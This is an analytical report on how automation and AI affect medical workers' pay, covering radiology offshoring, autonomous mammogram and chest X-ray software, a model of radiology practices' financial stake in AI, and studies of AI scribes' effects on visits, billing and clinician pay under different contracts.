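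These figures can't separate the effect of automation from that of chain ownership. Chains bought much of the equipment while they were also replacing independent employers and deciding how many pharmacists each store needed, so comparing pay at chain stores and independent pharmacies wouldn't isolate the effect of the machines. Comparing stores within one chain before and after a central filling site opened would hold ownership constant. That comparison could still miss an effect on pay if the chain set the same wages across a whole region, but it should show whether the stores cut pharmacists' hours.

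## Radiology from digital images to AI

People have twice predicted that radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, would be replaced, first by cheaper doctors in India in the early 2000s and then by AI from 2016. American radiologists now earn more than $600,000 a year on average.

### Digital images and readers abroad

Radiologists used to read scans on film, so they had to work where the film was. From the 1990s hospitals switched to digital image systems, which let radiologists open scans on any suitable screen. Speech recognition then turned dictated reports into text without a transcriptionist. Both tools saved time. Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) report in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* that people who commented on their work online thought radiologists had used that time to read more scans. These impressions are weaker evidence than output figures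 would be. If they're right, radiologists paid per reading earned more, while those on a fixed salary read more scans for the same pay.

Digital images also allowed radiologists abroad to read American scans. In the mid-2000s a radiologist in Mumbai or Bangalore probably earned less than $35,000 a year, about an eighth of an American radiologist's income. Yet *Offshoring Radiology Services to India* (Levy and Yu, 2006) found only about 15 radiologists in India reading American scans, and no sign that any American radiologist had lost work to them. Commentators had already begun to cite radiology as proof that globalisation threatened highly educated workers as much as call-centre staff.

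Payment and licensing rules kept most offshore radiologists out of the American market. Medicare doesn't pay for services performed abroad. Diagnostic Imaging's *CMS makes it specific* describes a revision to Medicare's manual that gave the example of a radiologist in India. Neither the radiologist nor the American facility that took the scan would be paid for the reading. According to Diagnostic Imaging, offshore readers also needed American board certification, a licence in the state where the patient had the scan, and malpractice insurance. It also reported that the Indian company Wipro had 12 radiologists reading American scans, but they couldn't legally bill Medicare because none had American certification or a state licence.

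The offshore business that did grow was night cover. The work typically went to American radiologists living abroad, who could read an emergency scan from Florida during the working day in Sydney. They gave a preliminary opinion, and a radiologist in the United States issued the final report. Because they could have worked in the United States for American pay, they were unlikely to accept Indian wages. The arrangement therefore spared American practices some night work but saved them little money.

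Even without these rules, India couldn't have supplied many scan readers quickly. It had about 5,500 active radiologists in 2005, and few had trained on the full range of scanners because the equipment was scarce. Remote readers often couldn't see a patient's earlier scans, which matters because radiologists find many problems by comparing old images with new ones. Surgeons also like to know whose judgement they are relying on before they operate, according to AuntMinnie's *Offshoring, teleradiology, and the future of our specialty*, which draws on Levy's work.

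Still, distance alone wasn't much of an obstacle. One radiologist in Bangalore with American qualifications gave preliminary opinions to a Florida practice for nine months without a notable discrepancy, and the head of the practice called him probably the best imager in the group. If Medicare and the states had accepted Indian qualifications, more Indian doctors would have had a reason to train for the work, and American radiologists might have faced competition from them ten years later.

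Levy and Yu thought computers were a bigger long-term threat to radiologists than offshoring. Tasks are easiest to send abroad, and to program, when someone can write down the rules for them. Simple tax returns, for example, went to both offshore accountants and tax software. Nobody could write down the rules for reading a brain scan, because radiologists recognise patterns learned from thousands of earlier cases. But Levy and Yu expected software to take over the simplest readings gradually. Modern AI removed much of the obstacle they described, because it learns from examples rather than written rules.

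### An extra fee for computer-aided detection

An early version of such software, called computer-aided detection, was already on sale. It marks suspicious spots on an image for the radiologist to inspect. The FDA approved it for mammograms in 1998, and its use spread after Medicare began paying extra for it in 2001, according to *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, by the economists Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik. Large studies in 2007 and 2015 found that it hadn't made diagnoses more accurate. Levy and Yu had themselves observed that the software caught some irregularities that radiologists missed but missed others that radiologists caught.

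Computer-aided detection raised Medicare's costs without saving any labour. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and Medicare paid an extra fee to whoever billed for the software. In a practice that radiologists owned, the fee added to their profit, but an employed radiologist had no automatic claim to it.

Payment still seems to determine which imaging software spreads. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) summarises a report by the data company MedScout, which found that reimbursement determines which AI tools come into wide use. Beger and colleagues also write that financial logic matters more than diagnostic value in determining which tools arrive first. So a hospital's purchase of imaging AI isn't good evidence that the AI replaces anyone's work.

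### Hinton's forecast and what happened to pay

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, advised medicine to "stop training radiologists now" because he expected software to soon interpret scans better than they could. American radiologists usually train for five years after medical school and often spend another year or two on a subspecialty. A medical graduate who started that training in 2017, despite his advice, would have finished between 2022 and 2024, and radiologists' pay rose quickly in 2024 and 2025.

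The number of American radiologists grew over the following decade. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) says AI caused this by making radiologists more effective and therefore more in demand. AI could be part of the reason, but demand for imaging was rising anyway, and the growth in numbers alone can't show how much each contributed.

Pay grew as well. Levy and Yu's comparison with Indian salaries implies that American radiologists earned roughly $280,000 in the mid-2000s. Consumer prices have risen by about 60% since then, making that around $450,000 in today's money. The 2025 average of $609,684 is about a third higher. Comparing the two figures is crude because the earlier one comes from a rounded ratio and the later one from a survey.

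Medicare cut imaging fees several times between those dates. From 2007 it capped what it paid doctors' offices for taking a scan. In 2011 it began paying for a combined CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis as one service instead of two, and from 2012 it paid less for reading a second scan of the same patient on the same day. These cuts are the most likely cause of any drop in radiologists' income around 2010. Practices that owned scanners would have lost most from the cap, and radiologists paid per wRVU would have lost from the combined CT code. But two income figures almost 20 years apart aren't enough to tell whether income fell, or by how much.

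The recent evidence is clearer. The doctors' network Doximity (2026) surveyed nearly 23,000 American doctors about their pay in 2025, and AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* reports the results for radiology. Interventional radiologists use live images to guide procedures such as threading a catheter through an artery.

| Average pay | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Change after inflation |
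|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | $571,749 | $609,684 | +6.6% | +3.8% |
| Interventional radiology | about $572,800 | $634,658 | +10.8% | +7.9% |
| All doctors | – | – | +2% | −0.7% |

The 2024 average for radiology comes from Allegretto's *Doximity* article on the previous year's survey, when radiologists' pay had risen 7.5%. The 2024 average for interventional radiology is worked back from its growth rate. Together, the averages imply that the two groups earned almost the same in 2024 and that a $25,000 gap opened within a year. One year of survey data could exaggerate the gap, because interventional radiology is a small specialty and different doctors may answer each time.

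A second survey, by the medical website Medscape, found that full-time radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*. That is $39,000 less than Doximity's figure, but Medscape also ranked radiology among the five specialties with the fastest pay growth.

These surveys measure total pay, not pay per unit of work. If radiologists read 10% more scans in 2025, a 6.6% raise would mean their pay per scan fell by about 3%. Neither survey reports output, so radiologists' total pay could have grown while employers or insurers kept part of what the software saved.

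### A shortage, but a patchy one

Hospitals have been raising pay because they can't find enough radiologists. Radiology was the seventh most recruited specialty in Doximity's 2025 data and the fifth most sought-after for temporary work. MedScout's report found that the shortage leads hospitals to buy AI to add capacity rather than replace radiologists. MedScout sells data to the industry, but its finding fits the pay figures.

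The shortage may be smaller than employers' complaints suggest. Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2026) reports that about 1,470 radiologist openings, concentrated in certain states, had been unfilled for two months or more in June 2026. The American College of Radiology's *An Ongoing Partnership* cites a federal projection that the supply of radiologists will be 90% of demand in 2038, compared with 88% for doctors in general. A 10% gap is enough to keep pay high, but a tool that let each radiologist read 11% more would close it.

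AI that reads scans doesn't relieve every staff shortage in imaging. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists, the people who operate the scanners, than a labour market of its size would normally have. That estimate comes from *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a commentary by Jones (2026) written with Patrick O'Donnell, who runs a local charity that introduces students to such jobs. Technologists there earn a median of about $142,000. If AI makes scans quicker to read and doctors order more of them, hospitals will need more technologists.

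Employers don't yet seem to hire radiologists for their skill with AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*, 82.4% of radiologist job listings don't mention AI, although 39% of doctors in Doximity's survey said that proficiency with AI already affected hiring and promotion in their specialty. The job listings also show that pay structures vary by employer. Groups owned by private equity firms offered a salary plus a production incentive in 60% of their listings, and independent practices were the most likely to pay on production alone. Only 1% of academic centres' listings offered any production-based pay. Software that speeds up reading would therefore raise pay soonest at an independent practice, and might not change pay at a university hospital until the next salary review.

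High pay also gives hospitals a reason to look for substitutes, so the raises that radiologists received in 2024 and 2025 may have strengthened the case for replacing some of them. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, the chief executive of New York City's public hospitals, said they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI immediately if they were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. He suggested letting software read mammograms and X-rays first and having radiologists check the abnormal ones, which could bring "major savings", according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system*.

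### Why 44% less reading need not mean lower pay

The best evidence that AI can reduce a radiologist's workload comes from breast screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. In MASAI, a randomised trial of 80,000 women in Sweden, AI sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read the lower-risk ones with its support. The radiologists did 44% less screen reading, about what one would expect if nearly nine in ten mammograms went from two readers to one.

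In early results reported by Fortune (2024), the AI-supported group also found 20% more cancers than two radiologists working without AI. Beger and colleagues more cautiously describe the two methods as performing equivalently. They also cite a British trial in which replacing the second reader with AI cut human reading by 46% with equivalent results.

A salaried radiologist in such a programme earns the same at first. Later pay depends on whether the hospital has other work for radiologists to do. Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to figures that Beger and colleagues cite, so a department that should have ten has about seven. Suppose each of the seven spends a fifth of the week on breast screening. A 46% cut in that reading would free 0.6 of a post, and the department would still be more than two radiologists short. It would have no reason to cut pay, and it might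 lose staff if it tried.

Temporary radiologists would be affected first. A department that uses them to clear a backlog can book fewer shifts as soon as its own staff have more time. It can also leave a vacancy permanently unfilled. Nobody's salary falls in that case, but there are fewer jobs than there would have been.

If a radiologist is paid per reading and earns 20% of their income from screening, 44% fewer readings would immediately lower their total income by almost 9%, unless other scans filled the time. Most American radiologists wouldn't lose this much from a MASAI-style system, because American screening normally uses one reader, so there is no second reading to remove. Software could save as much labour there only by shortening or replacing the first reading.

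AI doesn't help every radiologist equally, either. In an experiment with 140 radiologists, which Beger and colleagues also cite, some performed meaningfully worse with AI than without it. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI didn't predict who would benefit. An employer that raises everyone's output target by the average gain would cut the bonuses of some good radiologists whom the software slows down.

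### Software that reads alone

In MASAI and the British trial, a radiologist was still responsible for every mammogram. In September 2026 the German company Vara obtained European certification for software that can close a screening case without a radiologist if it classifies the mammogram as clearly normal. At least one radiologist reads each of the others. Vara says about 97% of screening images are normal, so the software could in principle remove a large share of all readings. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes the certification as the first of its kind in breast screening.

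The certificate allows European programmes to use the software this way, but national guidelines still have to permit it. A monitoring system tracks the software's performance at each site and returns the site to full human reading if the results move outside set limits, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

PRAIM, Vara's main supporting study, compared women whose radiologists used Vara's AI with women whose radiologists didn't, among 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. But they still read the mammograms and chose when to use the AI, so the study is decent evidence that the software helps radiologists and much weaker evidence about what happens when no radiologist reads the mammograms.

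Chest X-rays reached this stage earlier. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in March 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, and Danish researchers tested it on the X-rays of 1,529 patients, according to AuntMinnie. Hospitals have been slower to use it without a radiologist. According to Oxipit, a Norwegian pilot that followed a purchase in late 2024 was to use ChestLink to draft reports for radiologists, with autonomous use as a later aim. The Swedish imaging company Sectra agreed to buy Oxipit in a deal due to close in March 2026 (AuntMinnie's *Sectra to acquire AI radiology developer Oxipit*). Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* markets the tool to departments that are ready to remove normal X-rays from radiologists' worklists entirely.

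Radiology software in the United States is less autonomous. In June 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc software that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026). In November it gave the same designation to a report-drafting tool from Harrison.ai, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but isn't an approval, and both products only write drafts.

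In 2018 the FDA authorised autonomous AI in another specialty, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image, and Medicare pays for it. In radiology, the two main professional societies asked the FDA in 2020 to hold off on autonomous AI, including software that only identifies normal scans. They argued that nobody had shown how to ensure it would work equally well at different hospitals (Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). The concern was reasonable, but radiologists also had a financial interest in the decision.

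### When better AI starts to cost radiologists money

Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik model that financial interest. They start with a practice that earns a fee for every reading. AI helps the practice by making readings cheaper to produce, and it hurts the practice by removing some readings altogether. For the average scan that moves to AI-supported care:

provider gain = savings kept − margin per reading × share of readings replaced

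The margin is the fee minus the value of the radiologist's time. In the paper's example, with figures multiplied by 100 for readability, a reading pays $100 and takes $50 of the radiologist's time, so the margin is $50. Help from AI saves the practice $25 per scan.

Scans differ in difficulty along a bell curve, with the average at zero. The letter q stands for how capable the AI is on the same scale, and Φ(q) is the share of scans that are no harder than q. The software can help with any of those. To report a scan alone it has to be a full unit better than the scan is hard, so it can replace only a share Φ(q − 1). Measured as a fraction of the fee, the gain is:

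gain = 0.25Φ(q) − 0.5Φ(q − 1)

| AI capability (q) | Scans AI can help with | Readings it replaces | Savings kept | Margin lost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| 0 | 50% | 16% | 0.13 | 0.08 | +0.05 |
| 0.69 | 75% | 38% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | 0.24 | 0.42 | −0.18 |
| Very high | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

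When q is zero, the practice is about $5 better off per scan. As the AI improves, it has fewer new scans to help with and replaces more readings. The practice breaks even when q is about 0.69 and ends up losing $25 per scan. A group of radiologists could therefore welcome AI for years and then oppose a better version of the same product for purely financial reasons.

The practice is assumed to keep the $25 even for scans that the software reports alone, because it runs the AI service itself. Employed radiologists might not keep that saving. If the hospital or a software company takes it, radiologists lose $75 for each replaced reading instead of $50, and they start to lose overall at a q of about 0.07. They would then have reason to object even when the AI's ability only slightly exceeded the difficulty of the average scan.

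The model also assumes that fees stay fixed as AI improves, which is the assumption most at odds with the history of medical technology. Medicare cut the fee for cataract surgery as the operation got faster, and in 2026 it lowered the wRVUs for most imaging. A lower fee shrinks the margin, so the practice loses less on each replaced reading. But it also earns less on every reading it still does, and the formula omits that loss.

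A shortage of radiologists changes the result much more. The $50 for the radiologist's time is what that time could earn elsewhere. If a practice has a backlog of scans that pay equally well, time saved on one scan can be used to earn the same money from another. The time is then worth the whole $100, the margin is zero, and the practice gains from AI at every level of capability. American practices with unfilled posts are probably close to this now. If AI cleared the backlog, they would move back towards the table's figures.

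Salaried radiologists don't lose a fee when software replaces a reading. Fooken and colleagues give Danish hospital doctors as an example. A hospital with a fixed payment per case gains because the reading no longer takes up a doctor's time. The radiologists could still lose if the hospital later hired fewer of them, or if their union had less bargaining power in the next national pay negotiations.

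This theory uses invented numbers, and Fooken and colleagues say they don't attribute motives to particular decisions. It predicts stronger opposition to autonomous AI where doctors earn a fee per reading. The record so far is consistent with that, since the certificates have come from Europe and American societies resisted. But the FDA and the European certifiers apply different rules to medical devices, which could explain the difference just as well.

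### Three versions of 2035

Beger, Korchi and Agten each wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035, without seeing the others' versions. Korchi and Agten are radiologists, and Beger works for GE HealthCare, which makes scanners. All three expect AI to handle most routine readings while radiologists remain accountable. They disagree about how many radiologists there will be and what they will earn:

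| | Korchi: expansion | Beger: fewer posts | Agten: separate tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of radiologists | Grows with demand for imaging | Falls | Falls, and the profession splits |
| Work | More complex cases and more contact with patients | Ambiguous and high-stakes cases, plus responsibility for AI reports | Depends on the tier |
| Pay and security | Strong across the profession | Strong for those who keep a job | High for a small elite, poor for those who audit AI |

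Korchi and Beger in effect disagree about whether the number of scans will grow faster than the number each radiologist can handle. The number of radiologists hospitals need is the first number divided by the second. Suppose AI lets each radiologist handle 50% more scans by 2035. Hospitals would then need 20% more radiologists if the number of scans grows by 80%, but 20% fewer if it grows by only 20%.

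Korchi expects growing demand for scans to outweigh the labor AI saves, because AI will make scans more useful, for example by extracting measurements that predict disease. Beger replies that higher output per worker has meant fewer workers in every industry that automated at scale. That claim is too strong, because American hospitals didn't reduce their total staff after they adopted electronic records, and the number of radiologists has grown since 2016. Beger's argument about the future is better, since AI may remove the need for a radiologist to read some scans, which no earlier tool could do.

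Fewer jobs wouldn't necessarily mean lower pay. In Beger's scenario, the remaining radiologists do harder work and carry more legal responsibility. Their pay could rise, as accounting clerks' hourly pay did after 1980 while the number of clerks fell. Radiologists who finish training when hospitals have stopped hiring would not benefit.

Agten describes three separate jobs. A small group of subspecialists handles the hardest cases, oversees the AI and earns a great deal. A second group does ultrasound and needle procedures, which software can't perform. The third and largest group works remotely, checking AI reports in bulk for slightly more than a trainee's pay. Agten reasons that many radiologists are qualified to do routine readings, so if AI takes over most of that work, too many people will compete for what is left.

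Some of this sorting began before the current generation of AI. The share of American radiologists who do no interventional work rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). Among those who do some, the share who do mostly interventional work rose from 12.6% to 18.5%. The half who do none would have to learn or relearn procedures to move into Agten's second group. The 10.8% raise for interventional radiologists in 2025 also fits Agten's account, although the 6.6% raise for radiologists in general doesn't seem to fit a profession with a growing low-paid tier.

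Low pay for the third group would also depend on who may do the work. As long as the law requires a fully trained radiologist's signature, those who can sign will be scarce, and other hospitals will compete for them. Their pay could fall to the level Agten describes if AI freed so many radiologists that they were no longer scarce, or if regulators let people with less training sign.

Vara's certificate lets software report clearly normal mammograms without anyone signing them. This weakens an objection some readers made to the three job descriptions, that the third group couldn't become large without new legislation because European law already requires a radiologist to sign off AI reports. The EU's human oversight rules for AI in medical devices don't apply until August 2028. But if regulators keep accepting automatic monitoring in place of a signature, hospitals won't need many low-paid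 auditors either, and the radiologists who would have done that job will have to find other work.

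## Who receives the gain from AI scribes

AI scribes draft notes and leave the diagnosis to the doctor, so they threaten doctors' jobs much less than software that reads scans. They are also very common. Every large American health system in a recent survey had adopted AI for clinical documentation, according to *Administrative AI* (2026), a report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology.

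The main studies of AI scribes measure time, visits and billed output, but none measures what clinicians earn. The effect of any changes on pay depends on the clinician's contract.

### Three estimates

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compares doctors at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) who started using an AI scribe with colleagues who didn't. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues) pools data from five academic health systems. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) follows doctors in a six-hospital academic network that gave them access at different times. All three studies use difference-in-differences.

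| | Holmgren and colleagues | Rotenstein and colleagues | Aslim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 (draft) |
| Sample | 1,565 doctors, 698 with a scribe | 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 with a scribe | 1,868 doctors |
| Who counts as having a scribe | Volunteers | Mostly volunteers | Every doctor with access |
| Documentation time | Not measured | 16 minutes less per 8 hours of appointments | Fell sharply |
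| Visits | +0.80 a week | +0.49 a week | +5 to 6 a month |
| Output | +1.81 RVUs a week | Not measured | +35 wRVUs a month |
| Revenue at Medicare rates | +$3,044 a year | +$167 a month | Not measured |

According to a summary from UCSF, output there rose by 5.8% and visits by 2.8%, so about half of the gain came from extra visits and half from more RVUs per visit. Insurers didn't reject more claims. Holmgren and colleagues couldn't tell whether RVUs per visit rose because doctors provided more services or because they changed how they billed.

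The half-visit gain in the five-system study is relative to clinicians without a scribe. Average weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others. A doctor on productivity pay could therefore have benefited from the scribe and still earned less than the year before.

Most of the extra visits were also with clinicians other than fully qualified doctors. With a scribe, nurse practitioners and physician assistants saw 1.94 more patients a week, while fully qualified doctors saw 0.24 more, an increase that could be due to chance. Primary care clinicians saved the most documentation time of any specialty group, 27 minutes per eight hours of appointments, but didn't see measurably more patients.

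UCSF was one of the five systems and supplied almost a third of the clinicians with scribes, so the first two studies aren't independent.

### Does the UCSF figure count work or total RVUs?

Employers pay doctors for work RVUs, but Medicare's fee is also based on RVUs for overhead and malpractice insurance. Holmgren and colleagues call their measure "total RVUs", which could mean the full Medicare value of each visit or the sum of a doctor's work RVUs.

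UCSF's percentages make work units much more likely. If 1.81 RVUs is 5.8% of a doctor's weekly output, that output is about 31 RVUs. If 0.80 visits is 2.8%, the doctor has about 29 visits a week:

31.2 RVUs ÷ 28.6 visits ≈ 1.1 RVUs per visit

A short, simple follow-up visit counts for 1.30 work units, and the 99214 visit described earlier counts for 1.92. In total units, a 99214 visit counts for 4.06 in an office and 2.53 in a hospital-based clinic. An average of 1.1 is far too low to be a count of total units. It is a little low even for work units, perhaps because some encounters carry few units or none.

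The $3,044 therefore probably understates the revenue. It counts only payment for the doctor's work: 1.81 work RVUs (wRVUs) a week, times 52 weeks, times Medicare's 2025 conversion factor of about $32.35. The yearly gain of 94 wRVUs equals 49 visits coded 99214. At 2026 fees, those visits would bring in about $6,650 in an office. In a hospital-based clinic they would bring in $4,140, plus Medicare's separate payment to the hospital for overhead.

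The doctor's share also depends on whether the 94 units are work units or total units. At $50 per work unit (wRVU), 94 work units add $4,700 to the doctor's pay. If the 94 were total units, they would contain only about 45 work units, which would add $2,200.

### Why one estimate is so much larger

Aslim and colleagues estimate an increase of about 35 wRVUs a month, or 8 a week, which is more than four times the UCSF estimate. They describe this increase as about 21% of the average before doctors had access (20% in the abstract). But they give that average as 226.8, and 35 is 15% of 226.8. An increase of 35 would be 21% of an average of about 167, so either one of the numbers is wrong or the percentage refers to a different group of doctors.

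Even 15% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Suppose a doctor had six more visits a month, all at the highest level for an established patient (2.80 wRVUs), and three existing visits moved up from 1.30 to 2.80. Together these changes would add 21.3 wRVUs, well short of the gain of 35. A more realistic 5.5 extra visits at 1.92 wRVUs each would add about 11. The rest could come from procedures or hospital work, but the paper doesn't break it down. Doctors with access used the scribe for an average of 29 notes a month, so the gain comes to 1.2 wRVUs per AI-drafted note, almost the value of an additional short visit.

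Aslim and colleagues say the gain reflects care that doctors actually delivered rather than an increase in coding intensity, but they don't test this. They also suggest that doctors used to bill some visits at too low a level and can now bill them correctly. That change would itself raise coding intensity, even if every new bill is accurate. Researchers could test the claim by comparing the bills with recordings of the visits, but they would have to start soon after each visit because the network keeps recordings for only 30 days.

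The paper's estimate is, however, less likely than the UCSF study's to be biased by which doctors chose to use a scribe. Its doctors didn't know in advance when they would get access, and the estimate includes those who hardly used the scribe. At UCSF, doctors chose whether to adopt one. A doctor who was already planning to see more patients may have been more likely to volunteer, and the study's estimate would then include some growth that the scribe didn't cause.

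Differences in measurement explain some of the remaining gap. Rotenstein and colleagues counted only fees for visits, so their revenue figure leaves out procedures. That figure, $167 a month, works out at roughly $79 for each extra visit. Medicare pays more than that for a 99214 visit even in a hospital-based clinic, so extra visits alone could account for the revenue, without any rise in coding. Use was also light, with only 32% of adopters using the scribe for at least half of their visits. Those who did gained a full visit a week. The study's most reliable estimates cover only the first five months, whereas Aslim and colleagues followed doctors for a year.

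Two randomised trials avoid the problem of volunteers, but Rotenstein and colleagues cite only their results on time, not revenue. The first trial compared two scribe products with no scribe. One product reduced documentation time by 9.5%, and the other had no significant effect. In the second trial, doctors with a scribe spent less total time in the electronic record, but they didn't do significantly less work outside working hours once the researchers excluded outliers.

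Human scribes can save doctors more time than that. They cut documentation time by 36% in a study of two emergency departments, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. A Massachusetts health system had AI draft the notes and human scribes finish them. Doctors did less work after hours and their financial productivity improved, I.M. Matters (2025) reports, but that study can't isolate the AI's effect.

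The Peterson Health Technology Institute gives a far smaller time saving, about two hours per doctor per year. A doctor who saved 16 minutes per eight hours of appointments would save that much in eight clinic days. Results vary so much by product and by user that a hospital can't safely assume its own doctors will match any of these averages.

### The gain under three contracts

Public information on subscription prices is scarce. In a blog post about the UCSF study, Renard (2026) puts the cost at $1,200 to $3,600 per doctor per year. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) point out in *Policy brief* that Doximity now offers doctors a free scribe, so prices may fall.

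The table below uses the UCSF gain of 94 wRVUs a year, worth $6,650 to an office practice at Medicare rates, and a subscription of $2,400. Under the first contract, the doctor earns $50 per wRVU. Under the third, the doctor earns a salary plus $50 for each wRVU above a threshold, which the employer raises by 94.

| Change per year | Doctor, if output rises | Employer, if output rises | Doctor, if output stays the same | Employer, if output stays the same |
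|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per wRVU | +$4,700 | −$450 | 0 | −$2,400 |
| Fixed salary | 0 | +$4,250 | 0 | −$2,400 |
| Raised threshold | 0 | +$4,250 | −$4,700 | +$2,300 |

When doctors are paid per wRVU, the doctor gets the entire net gain and the employer loses slightly. Medicare pays the practice about $70.63 for each wRVU, of which $50 goes to the doctor, so the employer needs 116 extra wRVUs a year to cover the subscription. The average UCSF doctor in the study gains fewer than that because they produce only about 1,600 wRVUs a year in clinic. A busier doctor who produces 5,000 and also gained 5.8% would easily pass 116. That doctor would earn $14,500 more, and the employer would keep about $3,600 after the subscription. Private insurers' higher fees would add to the employer's share. A doctor who owns the practice would receive both shares.

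A salaried doctor gets no extra money but might get some time. The five-system results imply that a doctor with two days of clinic a week would spend about 27 fewer minutes a week in the electronic record. An extra half-visit a week would take up around 15 of those minutes. Clinicians' work outside scheduled hours didn't fall significantly in the main analysis.

Nurse practitioners and physician assistants may be in the weakest position to receive the gain. They had the largest increase in visits of any qualified group, about 6%. But about half of US medical groups pay them only a salary or hourly wage, which wouldn't rise with the extra visits.

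Of the three contracts, only the one with a raised threshold can reduce a doctor's total pay. If the scribe doesn't help a particular doctor, the employer still gains $2,300, because it saves more on the bonus than it spends on the software. An employer could also set the threshold using an optimistic estimate. Riverside Health in Virginia reported an 11% rise in wRVUs, a figure that Dai and colleagues take from its scribe vendor, Abridge. Suppose a hospital expected the same increase from a doctor who produced 5,000 wRVUs with a threshold of 4,500, and so raised the threshold by 550. If the doctor's output rose by only 94, the bonus would drop from $25,000 to $2,200.

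### What employers have done so far

In Doximity's 2026 survey, a fifth of American doctors said they already face higher productivity expectations because of AI, and 42% worried that they will in the future (Hughes 2026, *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*). *The uneasy truce between physicians and AI in 2026*, from Becker's ASC, reports that 23% of women and 18% of men said expectations had already risen.

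These answers don't show that employers have changed anyone's pay. A manager can ask a doctor to see more patients without changing the contract, and a doctor on productivity pay might welcome the extra patients if appointments were hard to fill. The survey asked about AI in general, not only scribes.

The health systems in the studies were more lenient. UCSF added no productivity requirement when it gave doctors a scribe, and none of the five systems required extra appointments in return for one. The studies and the survey coverage include no report of an employer raising a threshold or cutting a pay rate because of a scribe. But academic systems that agree to join research may not be typical, and these were early rollouts, when managers wanted doctors to try the software. Employers that review contracts only every few years may not have had time to respond.

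Hospitals may also buy scribes to keep doctors from leaving. In a June 2026 Doximity poll, 82% of doctors said they were overworked, and 44% said they were at least somewhat likely to leave clinical practice within two years. If replacing a doctor costs $250,000, a $2,400 subscription pays for itself by lowering a doctor's yearly chance of leaving by one percentage point. Dai and colleagues report that independent evaluations found less burnout among scribe users, but less burnout doesn't always lead to fewer resignations.

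Doctors disagree about who should get the money. In the Doximity survey, 44% said doctors should be the main financial beneficiaries if AI lets them do more clinical work in the same time. The figure was 50% in primary care and 40% among non-surgical specialists, according to Advisory Board's *Charted* (2026). Asked what should happen to pay if AI substantially reduces the time and effort a service requires, 43% said it should stay the same and 36% said it should change. Medicare already considers time when it values a service, so keeping pay the same would mean treating these doctors better than cataract surgeons were treated.

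Only 23% expected AI to raise their own pay within the next 12 months, but 67% thought that doctors who keep up with AI would earn meaningfully more than those who don't. Many therefore seem to think it more likely that their colleagues will fall behind than that they themselves will get a raise.

### Higher billing and the insurers' response

In October 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute published a second report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*. It warned that AI scribes and billing tools are increasing health spending because fee-for-service payment rewards more intensive billing (Pennic, 2026, *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*). One health system in the report collected an extra $1,004 per clinician per month after adopting a scribe. Its level 4 visits with established patients, the second-highest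 billing level, rose by 7%, and its level 5 visits rose by 5%.

The $1,004 figure also appeared in the institute's April report, which cites a document that the scribe company Suki published with the research firm KLAS. Vendors have a reason to publicise their most successful customers. It comes to about $12,000 a year, six times the estimate from the five-system study, so the figure shouldn't be treated as typical.

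There is less dispute in private that scribes raise billing at least somewhat. After a meeting of insurers, health systems and investors, the institute's director, Caroline Pearson, said they all agreed that scribes were increasing coding intensity (Trang 2026, STAT News). Riverside's results provide some support for this. Its scribes haven't led to more patient visits, according to Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, so its 11% rise in wRVUs probably came from more wRVUs per visit.

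The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the wider claim unsubstantiated and points to other causes of more complex bills, such as an ageing population. Ageing is a good explanation for gradual growth over many years, but it would not explain a sudden jump when a clinic starts using a scribe. Insurers told the Peterson institute that billing had jumped immediately, but they also have a financial interest, and the institute published no claims data to confirm it. Companies that make billing tools blame the billing system itself, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026).

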